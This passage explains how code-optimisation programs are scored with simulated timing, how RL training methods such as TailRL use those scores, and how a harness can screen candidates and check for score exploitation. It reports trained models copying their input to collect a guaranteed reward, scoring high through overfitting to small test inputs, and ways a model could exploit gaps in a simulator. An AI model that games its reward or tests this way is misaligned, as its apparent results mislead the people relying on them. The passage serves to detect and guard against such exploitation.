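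Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated time from gem5 instead. They trained a small Qwen model on PIE and rewarded each correct program with its simulated speedup. Before training, only 2.1% of the model's attempts were both correct and faster than the original. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy its input, which reliably earns a reward of 1. The new method, TailRL, gives extra weight to rare high rewards. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts had an average speedup of 7.7×.

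TailRL depends heavily on a noise-free score. At each reward level, it divides one unit of credit among the sampled programs that exceed that level. If 15 programs score 1 and one scores 3, the top program gets 2 units more than each of the others. Ordinary training would give it only 2/16 of a unit more, so TailRL makes the top program's advantage 16 times larger, even if the 3 is a timing error.

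The speedup of 7.7 is still simulated, and some large scores depend on the test inputs. For a problem that compares two strings, the trained model wrote a program with a speedup of 27. The program kept the original's main double loop, but it used simpler input and output functions and no longer cleared a 4-megabyte array at the start. These savings can be real, but the test strings were probably short, because with long strings the unchanged loop would take up most of the run time. Shypula and colleagues found a related problem in ten of the 120 optimized programs they examined from their model. The speedup in those ten came from declaring smaller arrays, which might be too small for inputs larger than those in the tests.

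A trained model could also exploit what a score leaves out. A division usually takes several times as long as an addition, but each counts as one instruction. Some simulators, such as ZSim, leave out the operating system's work, so a program could appear faster by shifting work to the operating system.

### Screening before timing

A harness can use a repeatable score to discard weak candidates and a clock to judge the rest. In the earlier plan for 1,000 runs, the harness timed 100 candidates four times each to choose 20 finalists. With 3% noise per run, the average of four runs has an error of 1.5%. A repeatable score whose error varies by 1.5% between candidates would choose the finalists about as well. An instruction count takes about one run per candidate, which frees 300 runs for timing the finalists. The winner still needs a confirmation run on real hardware.

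With gem5, the same screening would take about as long as 700,000 ordinary runs. Using gem5 therefore makes sense mainly when the target hardware is scarce or unavailable. Shypula and colleagues mention the advantage of being able to evaluate programs for ARM or RISC-V processors without the hardware.

The cutoff on instruction count has to be loose, because a candidate that makes better use of the cache may execute more instructions than the baseline and still be faster. The harness should also time a random sample of the rejected candidates to estimate how often the cutoff discards real improvements.

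In reinforcement learning, these checks have to continue throughout training because the model keeps changing what it writes. The harness can time a random sample of new programs at regular intervals and compare their average measured speedup with their average score. If the score keeps rising while the measured speedup stays flat, the model is probably learning to exploit the score. This comparison needs few timings. If 200 programs are each timed once with 3% noise and compared with accurately timed baselines, the noise adds only about 0.2% to the uncertainty of the average speedup.
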